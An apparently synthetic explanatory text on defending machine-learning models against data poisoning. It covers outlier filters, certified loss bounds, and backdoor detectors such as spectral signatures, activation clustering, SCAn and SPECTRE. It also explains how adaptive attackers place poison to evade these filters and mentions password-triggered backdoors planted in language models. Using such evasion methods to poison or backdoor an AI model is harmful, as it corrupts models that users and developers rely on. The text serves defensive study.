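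Message A has the counts (2, 6), the same as an average legitimate message. It differs from the spam centroid by (−3, 4), so its centroid distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Its slab score is |3·(−3) + (−4)·4| = 25.

Message B has the counts (9, 5). It differs from the spam centroid by (4, 3), so its centroid distance is also 5. But its slab score is 3·4 + (−4)·3 = 0.

The centroid filter treats the two messages alike, although A looks mislabelled and B is only unusually long. The slab filter would discard A and keep B, because it measures deviation only along the line joining the two class centroids. This makes it better at finding wrong labels, but an attacker can change a sample at right angles to that line without affecting its score.

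The training-loss filter works much like the slab filter for a linear model, except that training determines the direction that matters. Both studies trained support vector machines, which use the hinge loss:

L(x, y, θ) = max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

Here y is +1 or −1, and g(x) is the model's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. A linear model that outputs +1 at the spam centroid and −1 at the legitimate-mail centroid gives message A a loss of 2 and message B a loss of 0.

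### A limit on the damage from any attack

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a better one, so Steinhardt and colleagues looked for a bound that covers all attacks of a given size. Their attacker knows the clean training data and the filter, and adds εn poisoned samples to n clean ones. Both studies measure poison relative to the clean data, so 30% poison makes up 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, of the combined training set.

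They began with a filter that no real defender could build. It combined the centroid and slab scores and took the centroids from clean data alone, so the poison had no influence on it. For such a filter, the bound is

U(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ) + ε · max L(x, y, θ)

The sum runs over the clean samples, and the maximum runs over every point in the permitted region. The formula gives a valid bound for any choice of parameters θ, for three reasons:

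1. Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the poison that passed the filter. The trained model's total loss is therefore no higher than the total loss under θ.
2. Under θ, no poisoned sample that passed the filter can have a loss above the maximum, so the total is at most U(θ).
3. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean samples alone cannot exceed its total loss.

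A single θ with a small U(θ) is thus enough to limit every attack of that size. The bound also limits the error rate, because a misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1. An average loss of 0.07, for example, means the model misclassifies at most 7% of the samples.

That was the bound for MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 30% poison. The bound for Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, was 10%. The strongest attack Steinhardt and colleagues could find raised the error to no more than 4% on either set. They also tried two simpler attacks, which did less damage, so a defender who had tested only those would have overestimated the filter.

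For the digits, if U(θ) is 0.07 and ε is 0.3, the largest loss in the permitted region is at most 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. A loss below 1 means a correct classification, so a boundary exists with every permitted "one" on one side and every permitted "seven" on the other. This boundary correctly classifies any poison that passes the filter, so adding that poison does little to move the model away from it.

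The certificate assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, which is reasonable for a simple model with plenty of samples. It also assumes that removing clean samples with the filter makes little difference to the model. This is less obviously true, because the thresholds in Steinhardt and colleagues' example sit at the 70th percentile of the clean scores and so exclude a good deal of clean data. The researchers present the method as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, since the calculation requires clean data that a defender under attack would not have.

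Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB data set contains 25,000 film reviews, each labelled as positive or negative, with 89,527 distinct words. Just 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used centroids computed from clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many words unrelated to whether a review is positive, which enlarge the permitted region without moving the two classes further apart.

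If an ordinary review differs from the average in 225 words, by about one occurrence each, its distance from the centroid is √225 = 15, so the filter's threshold must be at least 15 to keep ordinary reviews. In an honest review, most of that distance comes from names, plot details and other irrelevant words. An attacker can create a review at the same distance that differs from the average in words that matter to the classifier. The slab filter limits this somewhat, but only along one direction in a space with 89,527 dimensions.

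### Filters fitted to poisoned data

A defender usually has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and must calculate the centroids from it. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with filters fitted to this mixture. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7, where the bound for the filter fitted to clean data had been 7%, and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The type of filter and the amount of poison were unchanged, so the difference came from the attacker's influence on the filter.

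Suppose each class makes up half of the clean data and all the poisoned samples carry the same label. At 30% poison, they make up 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3), or 37.5%, of that class. If they lie 10 units from the clean centroid, they pull it 3.75 units towards themselves, which reduces their own distance from it to 6.25. The centroid also moves away from clean samples on the far side of the class, making them more likely to exceed the threshold. With 3% poison, the centroid would move only about 0.57 units, which fits the finding that both image sets were provably safe with up to 5% poison.

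The slab filter can also be weakened by turning the line between the two centroids, since its score depends on that line's direction. If poison pulls one centroid sideways, a sample far outside the limits along the old line may fall well within them along the new one. In the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate, this let poisoned samples lie far beyond the centroid of the opposite class, and the centroid-distance filter was too loose to remove them.

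A defender can avoid the problem by fitting the filter to a trusted set of samples that the attacker cannot change. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies this arrangement in models that learn from a stream of data. The attacker knows the centroid or slab filter and all its settings, but cannot influence them. The study proves that the slab filter, under certain conditions, prevents an attacker from steering the model to a chosen set of parameters, however many poisoned samples they send.

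A trusted set would also help the nearest-neighbour filter if the filter measured distances only to trusted samples, because poisoned samples could then no longer count as one another's neighbours. But clean data cannot make up for a permitted region that is too large, as the attack on the film reviews showed.

### Attacks that take the filters into account

Koh and colleagues tested a situation that defenders are more likely to face, in which the attacker adds little poison and the defender fits the filters to the mixed data. The attacker added 3% poison, and the defender discarded the 5% of each class with the highest outlier scores and trained a linear classifier on the rest. They used four data sets, but their main results come from the two text collections that had been easiest to attack in 2017. The error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews.

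The same filters stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried. Those attacks maximised damage without regard to how unusual the poisoned samples looked. The 2017 attack on the film reviews took the centroid and slab filters into account, but in its original form could not evade a filter based on training loss. On their own, the results for the older attacks would be good evidence for data sanitisation.

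Discarding only 5% also limits what any filter could have achieved. The Enron collection in the 2017 study had 4,137 emails, about 1,240 of them spam, so 3% poison is about 124 emails. If all of them are labelled "spam", that class grows to about 1,365 emails, and the filter discards 5% of these, or 68. Even if its score ranked every poisoned email as more unusual than every clean one, 56 poisoned emails would remain. If half of the poison carried each label, such a score could remove all of it. A defender can discard more than 5%, but loses more clean data by doing so, and a score that ranks the poison as normal would still leave most of it in place.

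The five filters fail in two ways. Some are highly sensitive to a few samples, most clearly the nearest-neighbour filter, whose score depends on just five neighbours. If six poisoned samples share a location, each has at least five neighbours at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score, even if they are far from the clean data.

The low-rank and training-loss filters are also affected by groups of similar samples, though less directly. A large enough group can become one of the main patterns in the data, and the low-rank filter then reproduces it well and gives it a low score. (A later method called spectral signatures instead looks for poison along the main direction of a network's internal activations.) A model trained on the mixed data reduces its total loss more by fitting a group than by fitting a single stray sample. Once the model fits the group, those samples have a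 low loss and the training-loss filter keeps them. Koh and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot rely on poisoned samples having a high loss.

The centroid and slab filters are more stable, because 3% poisoned data can shift an average only slightly. This also makes them predictable. An attacker who can calculate the permitted region in advance can choose the most harmful samples that fit inside it, and on the film reviews these can do a great deal of damage.

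Anomaly detectors work well on independent errors, such as a faulty sensor reading or a typing mistake, because such errors rarely resemble or reinforce one another. But an attacker can choose all the poisoned samples together, so that each looks normal while the whole set does serious harm. The StingRay attack exploited the same weakness in RONI, which tested samples one at a time.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, can make a model more vulnerable to poisoned samples, even though it limits the influence of any one sample. A heavily regularised model cannot fit a few poisoned samples while remaining accurate elsewhere, as a flexible model can, so their loss stays high and they continue to pull the decision boundary away from its proper place.

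### Why two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, attackers can keep poisoned samples close together without weakening the attack. They can then evade the nearest-neighbour filter and still do as much damage as possible.

Their theorem concerns a defender who discards everything outside a fixed permitted region and then trains a two-class support vector machine or a logistic regression, another standard linear classifier. It assumes that the permitted region for each class is convex, which means that a straight line between any two permitted points never leaves the region. Suppose that an attacker can produce a certain model with some set of poisoned samples, however scattered. The attacker can then produce the same model with no more samples, placed at only two locations, one for each class. (Strictly, the theorem allows fractions of a sample.)

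In a support vector machine, a sample with positive hinge loss pulls the parameters in the direction y·x, and a sample with zero loss exerts no pull. If three poisoned samples from the same class, x₁, x₂ and x₃, all have positive loss, their total pull is y·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), the same as that of three copies of their average. The average also has positive loss, because a linear model's output at the average is the average of its three outputs. The filter accepts a convex region, so the average passes whenever the three original samples do.

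The theorem's conditions hold only approximately in practice. The region inside a sphere around a centroid and the slab between two parallel planes are both convex, but a filter fitted to the mixed data moves when the poison changes. The nearest-neighbour filter's region is usually not convex, since it can consist of separate patches around separate groups of samples. In text data, word counts are whole numbers, but averaging two emails can produce fractions. Koh and colleagues rounded these to whole numbers, so the theorem no longer applied exactly, but the attacks on both text collections still worked.

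The theorem also suggests that a defender could delete exact duplicates, which is easy to do. But samples that are merely close together also have low nearest-neighbour scores, and removing every dense group would remove harmless newsletters and form letters along with the poison. Koh and colleagues' results do not show how well a filter that looks for such groups would work against an attacker who expected it.

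### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in Koh and colleagues' main experiments knows the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and the test set. Most real attackers would know less, so the increases in error are closer to a worst case than to what a typical attack would cause.

Koh and colleagues report that their indiscriminate attacks can still be strong when the attacker does not know the test set. The clean training data come from the same source as the test data, so the attacker can use them to estimate how much damage the attack will do.

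Knowledge of the training data is probably more important. The attacker uses it to work out where the permitted region lies and what model the defender will end up with. Whether it is realistic to assume this knowledge depends on the system. A spammer cannot read a company's inbox but can get collections of similar email, and someone who poisons a web crawl can download many of the same pages as the developer. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that security should not depend on secrecy and that determined attackers can often reconstruct what they need.

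In both studies, the attacker can add samples but cannot alter or delete existing ones. Finding the most harmful set of samples exactly is too hard, so Koh and colleagues used three approximations. A better approximation might raise the error further.

### What carries over to backdoors and neural networks

The 2017 certificate gives no protection against a backdoor, even if all its assumptions hold, because it limits the loss on ordinary data, where a backdoored model has a low loss anyway. A classifier could meet the 7% bound on MNIST-1-7 and still misread every digit that contained a trigger. Certificates from majority voting, by contrast, apply to individual predictions and do not require a linear model.

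How well the filters would work depends on whether the poisoned samples are mislabelled. A "one" with the bright corner pixel from *BadNets* and the label "seven" is otherwise still a "one". The certificate showed that all permitted sevens lie on the correct side of a boundary between the two digits, so a filter fitted to clean data would probably remove this sample because of its label.

A "seven" that carries the pixel and keeps its correct label is much harder to detect. Suppose the original image lies 10 units from the centroid of the sevens, on a scale where a fully bright pixel counts as 1. The corner is dark in all the clean images, so both clean centroids are zero at that pixel. Adding the trigger raises the distance only to √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, and leaves the slab score unchanged because the line between the centroids has no component at that pixel. A trigger is most useful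 to an attacker when it does not occur in clean data, and a slab filter fitted to clean data gives such a feature no weight. Practical clean-label attacks, such as the one by Turner and colleagues, also distort the rest of the image, which might raise the scores again.

Assuming that the attacker knows the test inputs is also much less demanding for a backdoor attack. Koh and colleagues note that most of their methods can be used to change a chosen group of predictions, for instance to make a fake-news classifier accept everything from one website. In a backdoor attack, that group consists of inputs containing the trigger, which the attacker creates. Koh and colleagues did not test this case, but the attacker would not need access to the defender's test data.

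The theory applies less well to neural networks than the practical lesson about adaptive attackers does. The certificate requires training to find the parameters with the lowest possible loss. Neural network training may stop at a worse solution, and an attacker could try to cause this, so Steinhardt and colleagues warn that their bounds would no longer hold. The short argument for the two-point theorem also fails, because a network's output at the average of three images is generally not the average of its three outputs.

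*Witches' Brew* (2020) provides a direct test on CIFAR-10, with an attack on individual images chosen in advance and no trigger. The attacker had altered 4% of the training images, or 2,000 in total. The following figures are averages over six runs:

| Share of images discarded | Poisoned images removed by the filter | Poisoned images removed at random | Clean images removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
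| 10% | 248 | 200 | 252 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 | 533 |

These numbers imply that the filter examined one class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned. At the lower setting, its true positive rate was about 12% and its false positive rate about 8%. Doubling the number of discarded images raised these rates to about 23% and 18%. Even then, more than 1,500 poisoned images remained in the training set.

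In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also used a trigger, poisoning language models' training data to plant behaviours that a password activates. The poison survived 11 defences that act on the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They report that even a defender who knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison in the data could not filter it out, and they recommend that developers also examine the trained model.

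## Finding poisoned images in a network's internal representations

Outlier filters on raw features struggle to detect a trigger as small as one bright pixel, because it hardly changes an image's distance from the rest of its class. But a network trained on the poisoned data learns to base its answer on that pixel, so its activations for a triggered image tend to differ from those for clean images with the same label. Four detectors look for this difference in the network's latent representations. Each needs a network already trained on the suspect data, and the defender normally trains a new one after removing the samples the detector flags.

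### Why triggered images end up apart from clean ones

According to Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, these detectors assume that poisoned and clean samples in the target class form two separate clusters, while the samples of any other class form only one. The researchers observed this pattern across a wide range of published attacks and offer two explanations for it.

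One is that the trigger produces a dominant signal that only poisoned samples contain. This signal has to outweigh the rest of the picture, as the yellow square did on stop signs.

The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule for the trigger. Recognising a trigger has almost nothing to do with recognising road signs, so the network in effect learns two unrelated tasks. Nothing in training encourages it to represent samples from both tasks in the same way.

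An experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, fits both explanations. They used GTSRB, a set of German road-sign images in 43 classes, and put a trigger on 200 images from a single class, or 0.5% of the training data. The trained network gave the target label to more than half of the triggered signs across all classes. When they pasted the trigger onto random images from outside all the classes, the network gave them the target label 98.7% of the time. It had evidently learned to respond to the trigger largely regardless of the rest of the picture.

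Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) add in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a mislabelled sample still resembles its true class. The network must distinguish that class from the target class on ordinary inputs, so it represents the two classes differently. In their plots of handwritten digits, the poisoned samples lay close to clean samples of the digits they really showed. This resemblance cannot explain why poisoned and clean images separate in clean-label attacks, where every poisoned image really belongs to the target class.

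These explanations all describe tendencies of ordinary training, which an attacker may be able to counteract. They also fit some triggers better than others. Abbasi and colleagues report that activation filters work against many attacks that use a fixed patch and wrong labels, but struggle when every sample has its own trigger.

### Spectral signatures

A group of samples that lies apart from the rest of its class stretches the class in that direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find the group:

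1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, compute the latent representation hᵢ of each of its n samples, and their average h̄.
3. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in every direction: C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ
4. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which they vary most. This is the top eigenvector of C, or equivalently the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are hᵢ − h̄.
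5. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)².
6. Remove the 1.5·m samples with the highest scores, where m is an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in the class.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

In a small example, four clean samples have representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one poisoned sample has (0, 5). The average of the five is (0, 1), and subtracting it gives (1, −1), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 4). The variance of the first coordinate is (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4, and the variance of the second is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 4.4. Their covariance is zero, so C has 0.4 and 4.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and v is (0, 1).

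The scores are the squares of the second coordinates. The clean samples score 1, 1, 0 and 4, and the poisoned one scores 16. With m = 1, the rule removes 1.5 samples, rounded up to two, which are the poisoned sample and the clean one at (0, −1).

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. They added either 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a target class of 5,000, which they describe as 5% and 10% poison. As a share of the whole training set, these are only about 0.5% and 1%. Two of their experiments give an idea of the range:

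| Attack | Poisoned images | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Same images, network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Aeroplanes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

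The last column matters because even a clean network makes some of these mistakes. In another experiment, the retrained network still classified 8.3% of the triggered images as cats, but a network trained without the poison did so for 8.0%. In most of the other runs, the filter left at most one poisoned image. Tran and colleagues report similar results from repeated runs, but only for attacks that had reached a success rate of about 90%, so these results are less informative about weaker backdoors.

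Applying the same calculation to the pixels failed. Scoring samples by the length of their representation or by a random direction also failed, because the poisoned and clean samples overlapped too much. Adding poisoned cars to the cats raised the largest singular value of the centred representations from 1,017 to 1,884, but raised the second only from 892 to 1,031. The poison had created a new direction of variation, and the filter has to use that direction to find the poisoned samples.

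Because the method works on vectors, it also applies to models that don't process images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies how to tune it for models trained on program code. Attacks on these models reached a 100% success rate even at a poison rate of 1%.

### The condition for separation

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the poisoned samples are far enough from the clean ones. Let μ_c and μ_p be the averages of the clean and poisoned representations, and let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. Let σ² be a limit on the variance of each group in every direction. The condition is

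‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If this condition holds, a threshold on the distance from the average along v separates the two groups almost completely, with less than a fraction ε of the clean samples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples within it. At ε = 0.05, a filter with this threshold would remove more than 95% of the poisoned samples and less than 5% of the clean ones.

The reason lies in the covariance of the mixture. With d = μ_c − μ_p, and C_c and C_p for the covariances of the two groups, it is

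C = (1 − ε)C_c + εC_p + ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ

The first two terms are natural variation and contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term comes from the gap between the groups and adds ε(1 − ε)‖d‖² in the direction of that gap. Under the condition, this added variance is at least 6(1 − ε)σ², which is more than three times the largest natural variance, so the direction of greatest variation must point largely along the gap.

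The five samples above satisfy the condition. The gap is 5, the clean samples have a variance of 0.5 in each direction, and ε is 0.2, so the squared gap of 25 exceeds the required minimum of 6 × 0.5/0.2 = 15.

The method needs a wider gap when there is less poison. With 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, ε is about 4.8% and the gap must be at least 11.2σ. With 50 poisoned images, it must be at least 24.6σ. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so the method may work with smaller gaps, but the required gap would still grow as the amount of poison fell.

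The gap between a network's representations of poisoned and clean images depends on the attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that a network represents much like the clean images of the target class. The paper also tests spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Although the defender knew which class to search and flagged about 135 images, the filter found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

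### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues look for a separate cluster instead of a single direction. They train a network on the untrusted data, take the activations of its last hidden layer and group them by class. They reduce each activation vector to ten numbers using independent component analysis, which expresses data as a combination of statistically independent parts. They then divide each class into two clusters using k-means, which alternates between assigning samples to the nearer of two centres and moving each centre to the average of its samples.

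*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. The defender therefore has to decide whether one of them is poisoned, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three tests for this.

The most reliable way to check a suspicious cluster was to train another network without it, then use that network to classify the cluster's samples. The new network mostly gives clean samples their training label and mislabelled poison its true label. If l samples receive their training label and p receive the most common other label, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned when l/p is below 1. In the reported tests, the ratio never exceeded 0.13 for poisoned clusters and was never below 3.5 for clean ones. The test assumes that poisoned samples are mislabelled, so clean-label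 poison, which is correctly labelled, might pass.

Comparing the sizes of the two clusters requires no retraining. Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, while a poisoned class splits into a large cluster and a small one. But a clean class of handwritten fours split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71. The remaining test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

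The clustering itself was nearly perfect on all three of their datasets:

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned share of the target class | Accuracy in separating poisoned from clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | inverted pixels in a corner | 10% | 99.97% |
| LISA, American road signs | a mark like a Post-it note | 15% and 33% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | the signature "travelerthehorse" | 10% | 100% |

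Clustering the raw pixels of the digits was only 58.6% accurate. To check whether k-means would split a class by digit rather than separate the poison, the researchers merged the sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. K-means still separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy. They suspect that a network that never has to distinguish sevens from nines represents them too similarly for them to form separate clusters.

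The researchers poisoned at least a tenth of every target class in these tests, partly because they couldn't get a backdoor into the road-sign network with less. Smaller shares are harder for k-means to separate, because it minimises the total squared distance of samples from their cluster centres. If only 2% of a class is poisoned, splitting the clean images into two clusters may reduce that total more than putting the poisoned images in their own cluster.

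Inspecting clusters can also reveal the trigger. In the reviews, the most characteristic words in the smaller cluster included the signature, along with words such as "good" and "fun" that are odd in negative reviews. A defender can then correct the labels instead of deleting the samples. On the digits, continuing to train the existing network took 14 passes through the relabelled samples and reduced the error rate on poisoned and clean digits together from about a third to at most 1.6%. Training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

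### How natural variation hides the poison

The condition for spectral signatures limits the variance in every direction, including directions unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the first coordinate in the five-sample example measures something harmless, such as background brightness, and varies ten times as much. The clean samples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) move to (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and the other samples stay where they were.

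The variance of the first coordinate rises from 0.4 to 40, while the variance of the second stays at 4.4. The direction of greatest variation is now (1, 0). The poisoned sample is average along this direction, so it scores 0 and the filter removes two clean samples instead. The condition also fails, because the largest clean variance is 50, and 25 is below 6 × 50/0.2 = 1,500.

Yet the poisoned sample is as far from the others along the second coordinate as before. Whitening makes this distance visible again. It subtracts the clean average μ from each vector and rescales the result so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction:

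h̃ = S^(−1/2)(h − μ)

where S is the covariance of the clean samples. Here μ is (0, 0) and the clean variances are 50 and 0.5, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 7.07 and the second by 0.707. The direction of greatest variation is then (0, 1) again. The scores after whitening use distances from the clean average:

| Sample | Original score | Position with more natural variation | Score there | Position after whitening | Score there |
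|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | (10, 0) | 100 | (1.4, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | 1 | (−10, 0) | 100 | (−1.4, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1.4) | 2 |
| Clean | 4 | (0, −1) | 0 | (0, −1.4) | 2 |
| Poisoned | 16 | (0, 5) | 0 | (0, 7.1) | 50 |

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on one form of natural variation by merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" class. It still removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet. But a network trained on the merged class no longer needs to represent cats and dogs differently, so merging them may have added less variation than it seems.

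Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean samples, but the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. If the defender used all the samples instead, dividing the coordinates by their standard deviations, √40 and √4.4, would give both a variance of exactly 1, so no direction would stand out. SCAn and SPECTRE solve this problem in different ways.

### SCAn

SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues proposed, learns the natural variation from a small set of trusted images. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation such as lighting or pose:

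r = μ_t + e

Here μ_t is the identity of class t, and the variation e has the same covariance S in every class. A smile, for instance, changes one person's face in much the same way as another's. A poisoned class contains two identities, one for the clean images and one for the poisoned images. SCAn tests every class for this:

1. Estimate S from the trusted images with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. It alternates between splitting each representation into identity and variation and recalculating their covariances.
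2. Randomly divide the training samples of a class into two groups and estimate their identities, μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which best separates two groups with covariance S. Reassign each sample according to which side of the midpoint it falls on.
4. Repeat the estimates and reassignments until the groups stop changing.
5. Measure how much better two identities fit the class than one.

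The measure is

J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)]

where μ_j is the identity of the group to which a sample belongs. S⁻¹ divides distances by the natural variation, as whitening does. With the variation from the stretched example, isolating the poisoned sample gives J = 40, while isolating the clean one at (10, 0) gives J = 5.

SCAn then standardises J and compares each class's value with the median across all classes. It flags any class whose value deviates from the median by more than about 7.4 times a robust estimate of the standard deviation. The smaller group in a flagged class is the natural one to remove.

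Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for an attack that brings the representations of poisoned and clean images closer together. The attacker mislabels triggered images from one source class, but also adds triggered "cover" images from other classes with their correct labels. The network therefore has to recognise the source class as well as the trigger.

They trained 1,376 poisoned networks on GTSRB for each kind of attack, and 320 on CIFAR-10. The comparison used 1,000 trusted images. The rates below count classes rather than samples, with thresholds that detect 95% of the poisoned classes:

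| Dataset and attack | Clean classes flagged by SCAn | Clean classes flagged by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ordinary trigger | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, with cover images | 0.15% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, with cover images | 0% | 21.1% |

SCAn clearly does better than clustering in both tests, but both used many poisoned images relative to the size of the target class. The attack with cover images on GTSRB used 800 mislabelled images, or 2% of the training data. An average GTSRB class contains about 900 images, so the mislabelled images would make up nearly half of a typical target class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker added 1,000 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000.

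In one set of experiments, a trusted set with 0.3% of the size of the dataset was enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. However, SCAn compares classes with one another, so an attacker can poison many classes at once to make high values of J look normal. With a trusted set of 1% of the size of the dataset, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. More trusted data helped as long as fewer than half of the classes were poisoned.

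The assumption that all classes vary in the same way suits faces and road signs better than some other data. Even among faces, people with both baby and adult photographs had unusually high values of J, though still well below those of poisoned classes.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, do without trusted images. They estimate the clean mean and covariance from the poisoned data, using robust statistics that a small share of bad samples cannot distort much. For each class, the method works as follows:

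1. Compute the representations, centre them and keep only the k directions in which they vary most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean samples robustly.
3. Whiten all the samples with these estimates.
4. Score each sample by its distance from the clean mean, giving more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary too much.

SPECTRE then removes the 1.5·m samples with the highest scores from the class that looks most poisoned, and the defender retrains.

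The robust estimate assumes that clean representations roughly follow a normal distribution. The algorithm searches for a measurement on which the samples vary more than they would under that distribution, discards the most extreme samples on that measurement and starts again. When no measurement varies too much, it uses the covariance of the remaining samples. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, whose square is almost 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 clean images, so SPECTRE has to reduce the number of dimensions first.

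If k is too small, the direction that separates the poison may be missing, and if it is too large, the robust estimate becomes unreliable. With k fixed at 20 or 100, SPECTRE removed almost none of the poison in its worst cases. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values. For each one, they run the filter, whiten all the samples with the covariance of those it kept, and compute the average score. A high average suggests that the filter has removed a distinct group, so they choose the k with the highest average. Choosing k this way removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. They find the target class in the same way.

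The score of a whitened sample h̃ is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(C̃ − I)/(‖C̃‖ − 1))

where C̃ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, measured from the clean mean, I is the identity matrix, ‖C̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal. Clean data alone would make C̃ equal to I, so C̃ − I shows where the poison has added variation. At α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the most variation. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which in the five-sample example puts about 98% of the weight on the second coordinate. An intermediate value works better because the poison sometimes spreads over several directions.

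They compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and activation clustering on CIFAR-10, using trucks labelled as deer with a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The target class had 5,000 clean images, and each method removed 1.5 times the true number of poisoned ones:

| Poisoned images | Attack success without a defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
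|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After retraining on data filtered by SPECTRE, the attack success rate was 0.1% or lower in every row. Spectral signatures did much worse with 250 poisoned images than in most of Tran and colleagues' tests, so their performance depends heavily on the trigger and the classes. With 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after filtering. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean images, but the filter removed only about 188 of 5,000, so differences between training runs may also have contributed.

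The researchers helped clustering in this comparison by specifying which cluster contained more poison, which a real defender would have to work out. But they also hindered it by reducing the dimensions with principal component analysis, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had found less effective than independent component analysis.

SPECTRE also did well against clean-label attacks. It removed all 125 correctly labelled deer images altered by one of Turner and colleagues' methods, while clustering removed 17 and spectral signatures removed one. When the trigger was made of faint stripes, it removed 248 or 249 of the 250 poisoned images. In one of these stripe tests, the same procedure removed only 2 images without whitening, 105 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 248 with whitening based on the robust estimate.

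Most of these experiments with wrong labels used trucks and deer. When Hayase and colleagues tried other pairs of classes, SPECTRE was usually still the best of the three methods but sometimes failed. The failures occurred when the attacker split the poisoned images into three groups, each marked with a different pixel, and used all three pixels at test time. SPECTRE removed 374 of 500 aeroplanes labelled as trucks, but the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. It removed only one of 125 dogs labelled as cats. The researchers suspect that the network had already merged the poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined.

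### What a defender needs to use these methods

All four detectors need a network trained on the poisoned data. For a large model, this means paying for two full training runs and not deploying the first model. The network must also have learned something about the trigger, though not necessarily enough for the attack to work. With 31 poisoned truck images, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, but SPECTRE found 30 of them. Detecting such a weak backdoor is useful if the defender plans to train a larger model that might learn it more thoroughly.

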